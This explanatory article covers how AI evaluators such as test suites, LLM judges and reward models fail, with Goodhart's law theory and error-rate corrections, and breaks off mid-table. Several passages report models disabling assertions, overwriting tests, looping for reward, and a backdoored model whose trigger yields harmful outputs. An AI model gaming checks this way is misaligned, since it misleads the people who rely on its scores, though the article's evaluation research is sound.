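# Detecting a failed evaluator: when the measure is met and the quality is missing

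## Proxies, evaluators and three ways a good score can mislead

An evaluation assigns a score or verdict to a piece of work, such as a program, an answer or a finished task. AI developers use evaluations to compare models, decide what to release and train the next model. They can seldom measure the quality they care about directly, so they score something measurable that usually goes with it. An evaluator has failed when it passes work that has the measurable feature but lacks the quality. Such failures are hard to detect because a failed evaluator can give the same scores as a working one.

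A small example comes from WebArena, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) for AI agents that operate websites. In one task, the agent must work out how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which adds up to 53, and WebArena marked the reply correct. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the case. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post by ddkang on the same research, shortens the reply to "45 + 8 minutes".

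The underlying quality is what people want an evaluation to establish, in this case that the user gets the right travel time. The proxy is the measurable stand-in for that quality, in this case a language model's judgement that the reply agrees with the reference answer. The evaluator is whatever turns the work into a verdict. Here it was an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade another system's output.

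Other evaluators include test suites, verifiers, reward models and human reviewers. A test suite runs a program on cases with expected results. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, takes real bug reports from open-source Python projects and accepts a fix if the tests that had failed now pass and the others still pass. A verifier applies fixed rules to the state at the end of a task, for instance by checking an airline's database for the reservation that the agent reported making. A reward model is a neural network trained on human preferences to output a score, and developers use it mainly to train another model to get higher scores.

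Each kind of evaluator has its own weakness. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, checks written in code are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Model-based graders can handle open-ended work, but their scores vary from run to run and need to be calibrated against human judgement. Human graders are the slowest and most expensive, but Anthropic treats their judgement as the gold standard.

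Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's LLM judge and loose text matching together inflated agents' performance by a modest 1.4 to 5.2 percent. *WebArena Verified*, a later re-evaluation, audited all 812 tasks and repaired the faulty checks. According to ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, the new version replaces the LLM judge with exact matching on structured answers.

### Wrong measure, broken evaluator, gamed evaluator

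The same high score can come from three different faults, and each calls for a different repair.

Sometimes the evaluator works as designed, but the proxy tracks something other than the intended quality. This seems to be true of BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. One of its items states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. On average, the correlation of BBQ's accuracy score with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). The analysis did not control for general ability, which raises scores on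 many benchmarks at once, so the result strongly suggests, but does not prove, that BBQ accuracy measures reasoning.

How far the tests in SWE-bench Verified mislead depends on which quality they are meant to measure. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written patches, without telling them who or what had written each one. Even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The maintainers rejected some patches over style and repository standards, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. All of these rejections count against the tests if passing is meant to show that a patch is ready to merge, but only some do if it is meant to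 show that the patch fixes the bug. METR cautions that the agents had one attempt, without the feedback a human contributor would normally get, and that none of the agents was newer than late 2025.

A broken evaluator, by contrast, passes work regardless of its content. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes in web applications, had a check for one type of attack in which the attacker tricks the application into contacting a forbidden server. The check counted any contact with that server, so agents on the same network could contact it themselves without attacking anything, and in trial runs they passed consistently. When Zhu and colleagues blocked this direct access, success rates fell by 10%.

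An evaluator that works properly on honest submissions may also fail because the candidate exploits it. SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive whose contents anyone could overwrite without the password. An agent could therefore replace the tests with an assertion that 1 equals 1 and score 100% without doing any task. That exploit was only a demonstration, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, found actual cases of exploitation in its own evaluation logs, including models that disabled assertions or wrote code to fit the specific tests. The center calls this grader gaming and distinguishes it from solution contamination, where a model gets hold of the answer, for example from an online walkthrough. In a contaminated run, the evaluator may be right that the answer is correct, but the ability that the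 answer was supposed to demonstrate is missing.

These categories can overlap. CVE-Bench also tested for an attack that infers a database's contents from deliberate delays, by looking for the delay command, SLEEP, in the database log. But the command can appear in the log without ever running, and this flaw inflated performance by 32.5%. The check could be called a wrong measure, because it tracks a word, or a broken evaluator, because it passes attacks that never happened. An agent that wrote SLEEP into every query to raise its score would also be gaming the check.

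These faults need different remedies. Debugging will not help a test that faithfully measures the wrong thing, and locking the test files stops one form of gaming but does not fix a check that passes everything. The faults also appear under different conditions. A broken evaluator misjudges even honest work, while a gameable one can look excellent until a candidate has both the means and the incentive to exploit it.

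### Verdict against truth

All three faults cause the same kind of error, in which the evaluator approves work that lacks the underlying quality. Comparing the evaluator's verdict with the work's actual quality gives four possible outcomes.

| | Work has the quality | Work lacks the quality |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator approves | Correct pass | False pass |
| Evaluator rejects | False alarm | Correct rejection |

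Sensitivity is the share of good work that the evaluator approves, so it concerns only the left column. Specificity is the share of bad work that it rejects, and it concerns only the right. The route answer in WebArena was a false pass. (Much of the literature writes "false positive" for a false pass and "false negative" for a false alarm.)

False alarms, in which an evaluator rejects good work, can distort a score just as badly. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of reproducing published research, partly because the grader penalised "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed the grading bugs and ran the model in a less restrictive software framework, though Anthropic does not separate the effects of the two changes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the coding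 benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, reports both kinds of error in the same benchmark. Some tests were so strict that they rejected working solutions, and others were so thin that incomplete fixes could pass. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken in some way.

Suppose an evaluator approves 90 of 100 submissions. Perhaps 90 are good and it judged every submission correctly. Perhaps only 50 are good, and it approved all of those along with 40 of the 50 bad ones, a specificity of 20%. Or perhaps none is good and it approved 90 bad submissions. The pass rate is 90% in each case. It depends on how much of the work is good and on the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity, so the pass rate alone cannot determine all three.

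The extreme case is an evaluator that approves everything. Its sensitivity is perfect, because it never rejects good work, but its specificity is zero. It makes no mistakes on a batch of only good work, so nobody can tell it from a flawless evaluator by testing it on more good work.

Anthropic advises writing a reference solution for every task, a known working output that should pass all the graders, to show that the task is solvable and the graders are set up correctly. This common and sensible precaution catches graders that reject good work, but an evaluator that approves everything would also pass the check. Testing specificity requires submitting bad work, and a source other than the evaluator under test must establish that it is bad. The WebArena reply was an accidental test of this kind, because the 63-minute reference answer showed that the judge was wrong to accept it.

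If the evaluator approves an item known to be bad, it has made at least one false pass. If it rejects the item, this shows only that it does not approve everything. Its specificity could still be very low, and it could still miss other kinds of defects. Rejections are more reassuring when there are many of them and the rejected items closely resemble the bad work that candidates actually submit.

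Scores alone can still raise suspicion. Zhu and colleagues looked for the bug in CVE-Bench because the agents succeeded every time at the forbidden-server attack. According to Anthropic, a 0% pass rate over many attempts by a capable model most often means the task is broken. People are probably more likely to read the logs after a zero than after a high score, because a high score looks like progress rather than a fault.

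### The argument that a score means what it is said to mean

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did, because they wanted to test traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They call such a trait a construct. As *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recounts, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl formalised construct validity, which is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the trait behind it. Researchers have to argue for construct validity with evidence that the tasks cover the whole construct, that the scores agree with other tests of the same construct and differ from tests of other traits, and that they predict behaviour outside the test.

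These questions remain open even when scores are consistent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can repeatedly produce the same score while covering too little of its target. In the extreme case, an evaluator approves everything, so its verdicts are perfectly repeatable but carry no information about the work.

For agent benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues split the inference from score to capability into two conditions. Task validity holds if an agent can solve the task when, and only when, it has the target capability. Outcome validity holds if a positive result indicates that the agent solved the task. WebArena's verdict on the route lacked outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven and in outcome validity in seven.

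*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, with 29 experts coding the papers against a common list of questions. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) presented evidence for construct validity. Most (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About a third compared their results with other benchmarks of similar abilities (35.2%), with a human baseline (32.4%) or with a more realistic setting (31.2%). Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so the other papers gave readers little help in distinguishing real differences between models from noise.

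The 53.4% figure, if anything, overstates how many benchmarks have good support, because it counts papers that offered some evidence, which could be no more than a suggestion that their design captured users' intentions better. The coding also depended on judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.524, where 1 would be perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it describes academic practice up to 2024 and may not describe the tests that matter most to developers now.

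Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a benchmark that scores answers to grade-school word problems by exact match. They judge it generally valid for grade-school mathematics but are less comfortable with reading its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. The test is the same in both readings, so validity depends on what someone claims a score shows, and people can still draw unsupported conclusions from a good benchmark.

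The choice of evaluator can affect the score. Desai and colleagues tested what predicts whether two benchmarks rank models alike, using the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks in their collection. A shared scoring format was a better predictor than a shared subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they classified format only by whether an LLM judge was used, the effect of subject disappeared. Two benchmarks can therefore agree because they share a grading method. This does not show that the judges are wrong, since free-form answers may require different abilities from multiple choice.

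### Where evidence about evaluators comes from

Theory addresses why a proxy and a quality diverge when someone optimises for the proxy, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Comparing an evaluator's verdicts with trusted labels gives its error rates on an ordinary mix of good and bad work, but the labels themselves may be unreliable. METR's maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written patches they were shown, although their projects had already merged all of them. Optimisation experiments push candidates towards a high score and track the quality separately, to find out when the two diverge.

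The remaining methods mostly look for particular faults. An empty submission tests whether an evaluator approves work regardless of content. Deliberately damaged work is a more sensitive test, because it shows whether one small defect changes the verdict. Canary items are test cases that no honest candidate can pass, so a pass indicates a leak, cheating or a broken evaluator. Audits of real evaluation runs show which of these failures have happened in practice, and how often. Covert tests check human reviewers by slipping known-bad items into their ordinary work.

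## Theory: why a measure can rise while the quality does not

Goodhart's law, the best-known account of how measures fail, came out of British monetary policy. Around 1970, economists at the Bank of England, among them Charles Goodhart, found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding to argue for lifting its direct limits on lending, since a stable relationship would let it control the money supply through interest rates alone. The limits ended in 1971, and within about two years the relationship had broken down. Similar relationships failed in most developed countries at the time. Goodhart noticed that the relationship almost always failed worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen to target. In Britain, it held for a narrower definition.

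At a conference in Australia in 1975, Goodhart put this observation in a half-joking footnote: a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant real regularities, not accidental ones. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings, whose sales may well predict births a year or so later. A government that wanted fewer births might therefore restrict ring sales. But couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying, so the correlation would disappear as soon as the government relied on it.

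Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, made a similar claim at about the same time, now known as Campbell's law. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was introduced to monitor. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that the police solve. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some he had probably not committed. The clearance rate went up, and the courts punished people less justly. Campbell took such evidence seriously but called it mostly anecdotal.

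The most familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which discussed the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had written about accountability the year before. She argued that the more people come to expect a certain exam result, the less the exam distinguishes between students.

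These three claims differ in strength. Goodhart wrote that a relationship will tend to collapse, Campbell described a pressure that grows with use, and Strathern made her claim without exceptions. None of them implies that the quality must fall. Pupils whose teacher drills them for a test may still learn something, even if their scores no longer measure how much. The claims also don't specify how a measure fails or how large the error becomes.

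### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both give short definitions.

In the **regressional** case, the proxy and the quality correlate imperfectly, so choosing the highest score also selects for whatever else raises the score, including luck. Suppose a developer gives a short quiz to 100 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. That version is probably better than average, but luck probably also raised its score, so it will tend to score lower on a new quiz.

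In an **extremal** failure, the proxy tracks the quality over the ordinary range of behaviour but not beyond it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, recall an AI agent that learned to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. Among ordinary players, a high score presumably goes with racing well, but the agent went round in circles collecting power-ups. *Embedded Agency* notes that this kind of failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour changes sharply as the search becomes stronger. Tests on ordinary candidates may therefore give no warning.

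In a **causal** failure, the proxy and the quality are correlated only because something else causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be longer and better, a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Selecting for high reward then produces longer answers that are no better.

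In the **adversarial** case, somebody games the proxy on purpose. Around 1970, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores improved, and the contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test. In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not expect this mechanism to affect their experiments, because their models were not powerful enough to use such strategies. They thought later models might be, and the US government's evaluation logs support this, since they show models disabling assertions.

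The mechanism matters because repeating the measurement reliably catches only random error. A lucky model will probably do worse on a second quiz, but the boat would collect just as many points in a second race, and a reward model that gives long answers higher scores would do so again. To catch the last two failures, an evaluator needs a different kind of test that does not share the flaw.

### How much quality a high score buys

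The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose a candidate's score is its quality plus random noise, and the two are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If a candidate scores 4, its expected quality is 2, because quality and noise have the same distribution and so contribute equally on average. The candidate is good, but probably less exceptional than its score suggests, since about one candidate in 430 scores 4 or more, whereas about one in 44 has a quality of 2 or more.

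More generally, with normal distributions centred on zero,

expected quality = score × (variance of quality) ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If the noise had a variance of 3, a score of 4 would imply an expected quality of only 1. Anyone who knows the two variances can make this correction, so *Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional error is the easiest of the four to beat. The correction does not change the ranking if every candidate's score is equally noisy, but it can if some scores are more precise than others. A score of 3 from a careful evaluation with a noise variance of 0.25 implies an expected quality of 2.4, which is higher than the 2 implied by a score of 4 with a noise variance of 1.

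In this model, a higher score always means a higher expected quality, because normal noise almost never takes extreme values. Many real quantities, such as financial returns, have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. The table shows how much this matters. In both columns, quality is normal with variance 1 and the noise has variance 3, but the noise in the right-hand column is heavy-tailed (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom).

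| Score | Expected quality with normal noise | Expected quality with heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

Up to a score of about 4, the heavy-tailed evaluator does no worse than the normal one. Beyond that, a higher score suggests lower quality. By far the most likely explanation for a score of 20 is a single enormous error, which can happen to a mediocre candidate almost as easily as to a good one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the same pattern more generally. With normal noise, they obtained only a weak form of Goodhart's law. When the noise followed a power law with a thicker tail than the quality's, score and quality were negatively correlated among the top scores.

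Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what happens in the limit. Suppose someone accepts only candidates that score above a threshold and keeps raising it. Under heavy-tailed error, the expected quality of the accepted candidates falls back to the average of all candidates, as if nobody had selected at all. The theorem has four conditions:

- The error is independent of the quality.
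- The quality has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. Roughly, when two independent errors add up to something huge, the cause is almost always one huge error and not two large ones.
- The tail of the quality is sufficiently thinner than the tail of the error. Formally, for some power *p* greater than 1, the chance that quality exceeds *t*, multiplied by *t* to the power *p*, becomes negligible compared with the chance that the error exceeds *t*.

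Kwa and colleagues also proved a counterpart for light tails. If the error is independent of quality, its tail shrinks faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and quality has no upper limit, then raising the threshold increases expected quality without limit.

The heavy-tailed result applies to scores without a ceiling, such as the output of many reward models. On a pass/fail test, no single error can count for more than one pass, although plenty of bad work may still pass. A ceiling can therefore prevent this particular failure, but it has a drawback. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent whose capped reward gives it no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

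Developers often train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model and, as a safeguard, penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each output. They hope that the reward model will score a model accurately if it stays close to its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that, when the reward is heavy-tailed, a model's average reward can rise without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. For example, if the reward model overrates a certain kind of response by a million points, a model that gives this response once in 100,000 times raises its average reward by 10 and otherwise behaves as before. Somebody who read 1,000 of its responses at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing one.

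Real reward models may not behave like this. Kwa and colleagues examined two small open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the rewards mostly looked normally distributed. They also searched for inputs that the larger model would overrate. The best they found earned only modest rewards, and the original language model would practically never have written them. They could not search every possible input, so rarer and larger errors may exist. Later reward models may also have heavier tails.

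But light-tailed errors do not guarantee that quality will keep rising either. If such errors were independent of quality, optimising harder should keep improving quality, yet Gao and colleagues measured a decline under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. A variant of one of their examples shows how this dependence could hold quality down. Suppose an evaluator scores very good and very bad work exactly but makes large random errors on middling work (quality between −1 and 1). The errors are normal and average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all of the very high scores still go to middling work, because a large error is much more common than an equally high quality. However high a score is required, the expected quality of the work that reaches it stays at 1 or below.

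Independence is therefore the hardest of the theorem's conditions to take for granted. Checking it requires looking at the evaluator's errors separately on good, middling and bad work, because a single average error rate would not show whether the errors vary with quality.

### Proxies that no search can exploit

Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe to optimise even if nobody knows how strong the search will be or where it will lead. They study reinforcement learning, where an agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions that may include random choices. Each policy has an expected score under the proxy and an expected score under the true reward. The proxy is hackable if some policy scores higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward. Otherwise, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true one.

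A proxy that gives every policy the same score is unhackable, because nothing can raise the score. An evaluator that approves everything would be an example. Skalse and colleagues call such proxies trivial and set them aside, along with proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. They ask whether a useful simplification can lie between these extremes.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot cleaning a house whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable, because no plan can score higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which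 the owner would prefer.

Even the two-room proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails, so it earns half a point on average from both the proxy and the owner. A second policy always cleans only the kitchen, which earns nothing from the proxy but a full point from the owner. The first policy scores higher on the proxy even though the owner prefers the second.

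Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If an agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, every unhackable proxy either is trivial or ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof relies on the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. When two nontrivial sums of this kind rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. The result also holds if the agent considers only policies within some fixed distance of the best proxy score, however small that distance is.

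Skalse and colleagues proved that for a finite list of policies that differ in behaviour, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists and need not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. But their proof starts with the true reward and adjusts it until a strict preference becomes a tie, so it does not help a designer who does not know the true reward to find such a proxy.

One objection is that no real search considers every policy. Skalse and colleagues largely accept this and call their definition "arguably too strict". A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no training process would ever find either one. The definition also treats a policy with a low proxy score and a high true reward the same as one with the reverse, although the first is usually harmless. They give the example that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate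 change. A hackable proxy may also never be hacked, and in one earlier experiment they cite, optimisation led to hacking in only five of nine settings.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition closer to practice. They start from a base policy, such as a model's behaviour before further training, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on what that policy does. Under their condition, as stated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If the base policy cleans each room with a probability of one half, it earns 1.5 points on average. The two-room proxy is safe by this standard because it leads the robot to clean at least two rooms. The attic-only proxy is unsafe because a robot that cleans only the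 attic earns 1 point.

The objection is valid if the theorem is read as a prediction that proxies will fail. But it does not make imperfect proxies safe, because developers rarely know in advance which policies a search will reach, and a stronger search may reach policies that a weaker one did not. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers should limit the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, and validate the result before deploying it.

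### What outputs alone cannot reveal

A faulty evaluation may show no trace of the fault in its results. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what anyone can detect by looking at outputs. In the paper's setting, someone changes part of an AI system, and a tester compares its outputs with the original system's.

The limit depends on the output shift, *e*, which is the total variation distance between the two systems' outputs, averaged over the test inputs. It is 0 if both systems give every output with the same probability and 1 if they never give the same output. A test's distinguishing advantage is the probability that it raises an alarm on the changed system minus the probability that it raises one on the original. Su and colleagues proved that, with *N* independent samples, this advantage is at most *N* times *e*.

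The bound holds because each additional sample can add at most *e* to the distance between what the tester sees from the two systems, and no test can have an advantage greater than that distance. In the earlier example, the model gives an overrated response once in 100,000 times, so *e* is about 0.00001, and 1,000 samples give an advantage of at most 1%. If *e* is zero, the advantage is zero at any sample size.

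A tester can still detect a small shift with enough data. Su and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed grows with 1/*e*², where *e* is the size of the shift. Their formula gives about 740 samples for a shift of 0.1 if the tester accepts a 5% chance of error. This assumes the tester already knows which difference to look for, which may be the hard part in practice.

The same bound applies to telling a flawless evaluator from one that approves everything. If one submission in 1,000 is bad, the two evaluators disagree only on that one, so *e* is 0.001, and their verdicts on 100 random submissions give a tester an advantage of at most 0.1. If all the submissions are good, *e* is zero. On an item known to be bad, *e* is 1, so a tester needs only that item to tell the two apart.

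Su and colleagues also ran an experiment on systems they built from small open models. They made six kinds of change, one at a time: replacing the model; altering its instructions, its tools, or the documents it could retrieve; changing the supporting software; and modifying its answers afterwards. They ran the original and the six altered versions on 120 artificial tasks each, with three pairs of models and three random seeds, which gave 7,560 scored examples.

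| Evaluator | Original system accepted | Altered systems accepted (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 97.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 99.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model | 99.7% | 94.1% |

The strongest judge thus accepted more of the tampered outputs than any other judge. Su and colleagues explain that the changes mostly left the answers correct, and that a more capable judge is better at recognising a correct answer. Leniency may also have contributed, since GPT-5-nano accepted more of the original system's outputs than the fixed rules did. The two explanations cannot be distinguished from the acceptance rates.

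Whether these approvals were mistakes depends on which quality the evaluation is meant to establish. Approving a correct answer from an altered system is a correct pass if the aim is to establish that the answer is right, but a false pass if the aim is to establish that it came from the system named in the report. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether stronger judges are worse at recognising bad answers. It does suggest that a better judge of answers won't necessarily notice that somebody has changed the system behind them.

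Asking the judge to look for tampering did not help. When Su and colleagues told GPT-5-nano to flag outputs that seemed to come from a system deviating from its stated policy, it flagged 54.0% of the original system's outputs and 52.6% of those produced under altered instructions. Stricter rules reduced the acceptance rate for altered systems to 73.1%, but they also reduced the rate for the original system to 85.4%.

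The fixed rules did catch changes when the tasks tested the behaviour that had changed. For example, modifying answers afterwards reduced acceptance to zero on tasks about keeping secrets. But a change that affects only untested behaviour can go undetected. Su and colleagues also added a harmful instruction that took effect only when a trigger appeared in the input. One altered model made exactly the same decisions as the original on the ordinary tasks, but 81% of its outputs were harmful on 58 tasks that contained the trigger.

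Su and colleagues could detect all six original kinds of change without examining any outputs, by comparing a digital fingerprint of each component with the one on record. But this check also raised an alarm when they reworded the instructions without affecting any decision, and it missed changes to components that the record did not cover. It also cannot establish whether the recorded system gives good answers, which requires some independent evidence of what a good answer is.

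## Comparing verdicts with trusted labels

The most direct test of an evaluator is to run it on work whose quality is already known and count its mistakes. Researchers call these known verdicts labels. Human experts supply many of them, and a program can supply others by checking the end state of a task. Anyone who plants a defect on purpose also knows the label in advance. Researchers can use the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity on labelled work to estimate how inaccurate its pass rate is and, within limits, correct it.

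### From error rates to pass rates

Let *w* be the share of work that is truly good, *q*₁ the evaluator's sensitivity and *q*₀ its specificity. The evaluator approves a share *q*₁ of the good work and a share 1 − *q*₀ of the bad work, so the expected pass rate is

*p* = *q*₁*w* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *w*).

Suppose an LLM judge passes 96% of good work (its sensitivity) and rejects 25% of bad work (its specificity). *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found similar rates for a group of 14 models. If 90% of the work is good, the judge passes 93.9% of all the work. If the good share drops to 60%, the judge still passes 87.6%. The pass rate falls by only about six points when the share of good work falls by a third.

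The same formula is a straight line in *w*, *p* = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)*w* + (1 − *q*₀). For this judge the slope is 0.21, so the pass rate changes by about a fifth as much as true quality does. The intercept is 0.75, so the judge would pass three quarters of a batch that contained no good work.

A shallow slope makes small improvements very hard to detect. Suppose one model does good work 75% of the time and another 80%. With perfect verdicts, that gap reaches statistical significance at about 530 submissions per model. With this judge, the measured gap shrinks to one percentage point, and reaching significance takes about 5,500 submissions per model.

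Solving the formula for *w* gives a corrected estimate of the true quality:

*w* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

This correction turns a pass rate of 87.6% back into 60%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's error rates from a small labelled set and uses the same relationship to adjust the pass mark instead of the score. With the judge above, a developer who wants at least 80% of the work to be good would have to require a pass rate of 91.8%.

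The correction divides by 0.21, which magnifies errors nearly fivefold. If the judge's specificity is 30% rather than 25%, a pass rate of 87.6% implies a true quality of 68%, not 60%. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. With 200 labels, half on good work and half on bad, it gives a corrected estimate for this judge of 60% plus or minus about 20 points, however many unlabelled submissions the judge scores. Labelling 200 random submissions and ignoring the judge would give an estimate within about 7 points.

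A weak judge can be worse than no judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when trusted labels are better used to calibrate a judge than to measure quality directly. Their condition implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 85%, and at that level it helps only if roughly half the work is good. They estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which users vote for the better of two answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

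The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on new work as on the labelled work. This assumption can fail if the new batch contains harder cases or if the judge has changed. The share of good work can differ between the two batches, as Lee and colleagues point out, because the formula solves for that share, *w*.

For an evaluator that approves everything, *q*₁ is 1, *q*₀ is 0 and *p* is always 1, so the correction becomes zero divided by zero. Every value of *w* fits the scores equally well, which means the scores contain no information about *w*. The same is true of any evaluator that approves good and bad work at the same rate, such as one that tosses a coin.

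Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found nearly this situation in a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects. Borrowing an error rate from elsewhere would not have helped. In an earlier batch, the gate had caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, a specificity of 22%, but using that figure to correct the 100% pass rate still gives a quality of 100%.

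The cause was mostly the way the system's parts were connected. An LLM judge inside the system read the conversations and noted suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220. Its scoring sheet had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it filed 113 of 114 notes about shopping carts and order confirmations under brand voice. The gate did not use those scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. Testing the judge alone would have missed this problem, which is a good reason to run labelled items through the whole system.

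### How many bad items a test needs

Suppose someone submits *n* items known to be bad and the evaluator approves all of them. That does not prove its specificity is zero, but it does set a ceiling. If the specificity were *s*, the chance of approving all *n* would be (1 − *s*) to the power *n*. Setting this chance at 5% gives the 95% upper bound,

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Known-bad items, all approved | 95% upper bound on specificity |
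|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten bad items are therefore enough to expose a seriously lenient evaluator, and passing all of thirty shows that it rejects fewer than one bad item in ten. When *n* is above about 20, 3 ÷ *n* is a good enough approximation of the upper bound. For the gate that missed all 23 defects, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 12% and the shortcut gives 13%.

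The same arithmetic gives a lower bound on specificity when the evaluator rejects all *n* bad items. At 95% confidence, the bound is 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 74% for ten items and 90% for thirty. If the evaluator rejects only some of the bad items, a useful estimate requires more of them. For example, 25 rejections out of 100 bad items give an estimate of 25%, plus or minus about 8 points.

These bounds assume independent items that resemble the bad work the evaluator will be given. Thirty copies of one defect provide little more evidence than a single item. Finding bad items by random sampling can also require a lot of labelling. In Jain and colleagues' data, about 7.5% of the work was bad, so collecting 30 bad items at random would mean labelling about 400.

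### Measures that reveal a lenient judge

People often report a judge's accuracy, which is how often it agrees with the labels. Accuracy can favour an evaluator that approves all work without checking it. The table compares such an evaluator with the judge from the earlier example, on a batch in which 90% of the work is good.

| Measure | Approves everything | Example judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 88.9% |
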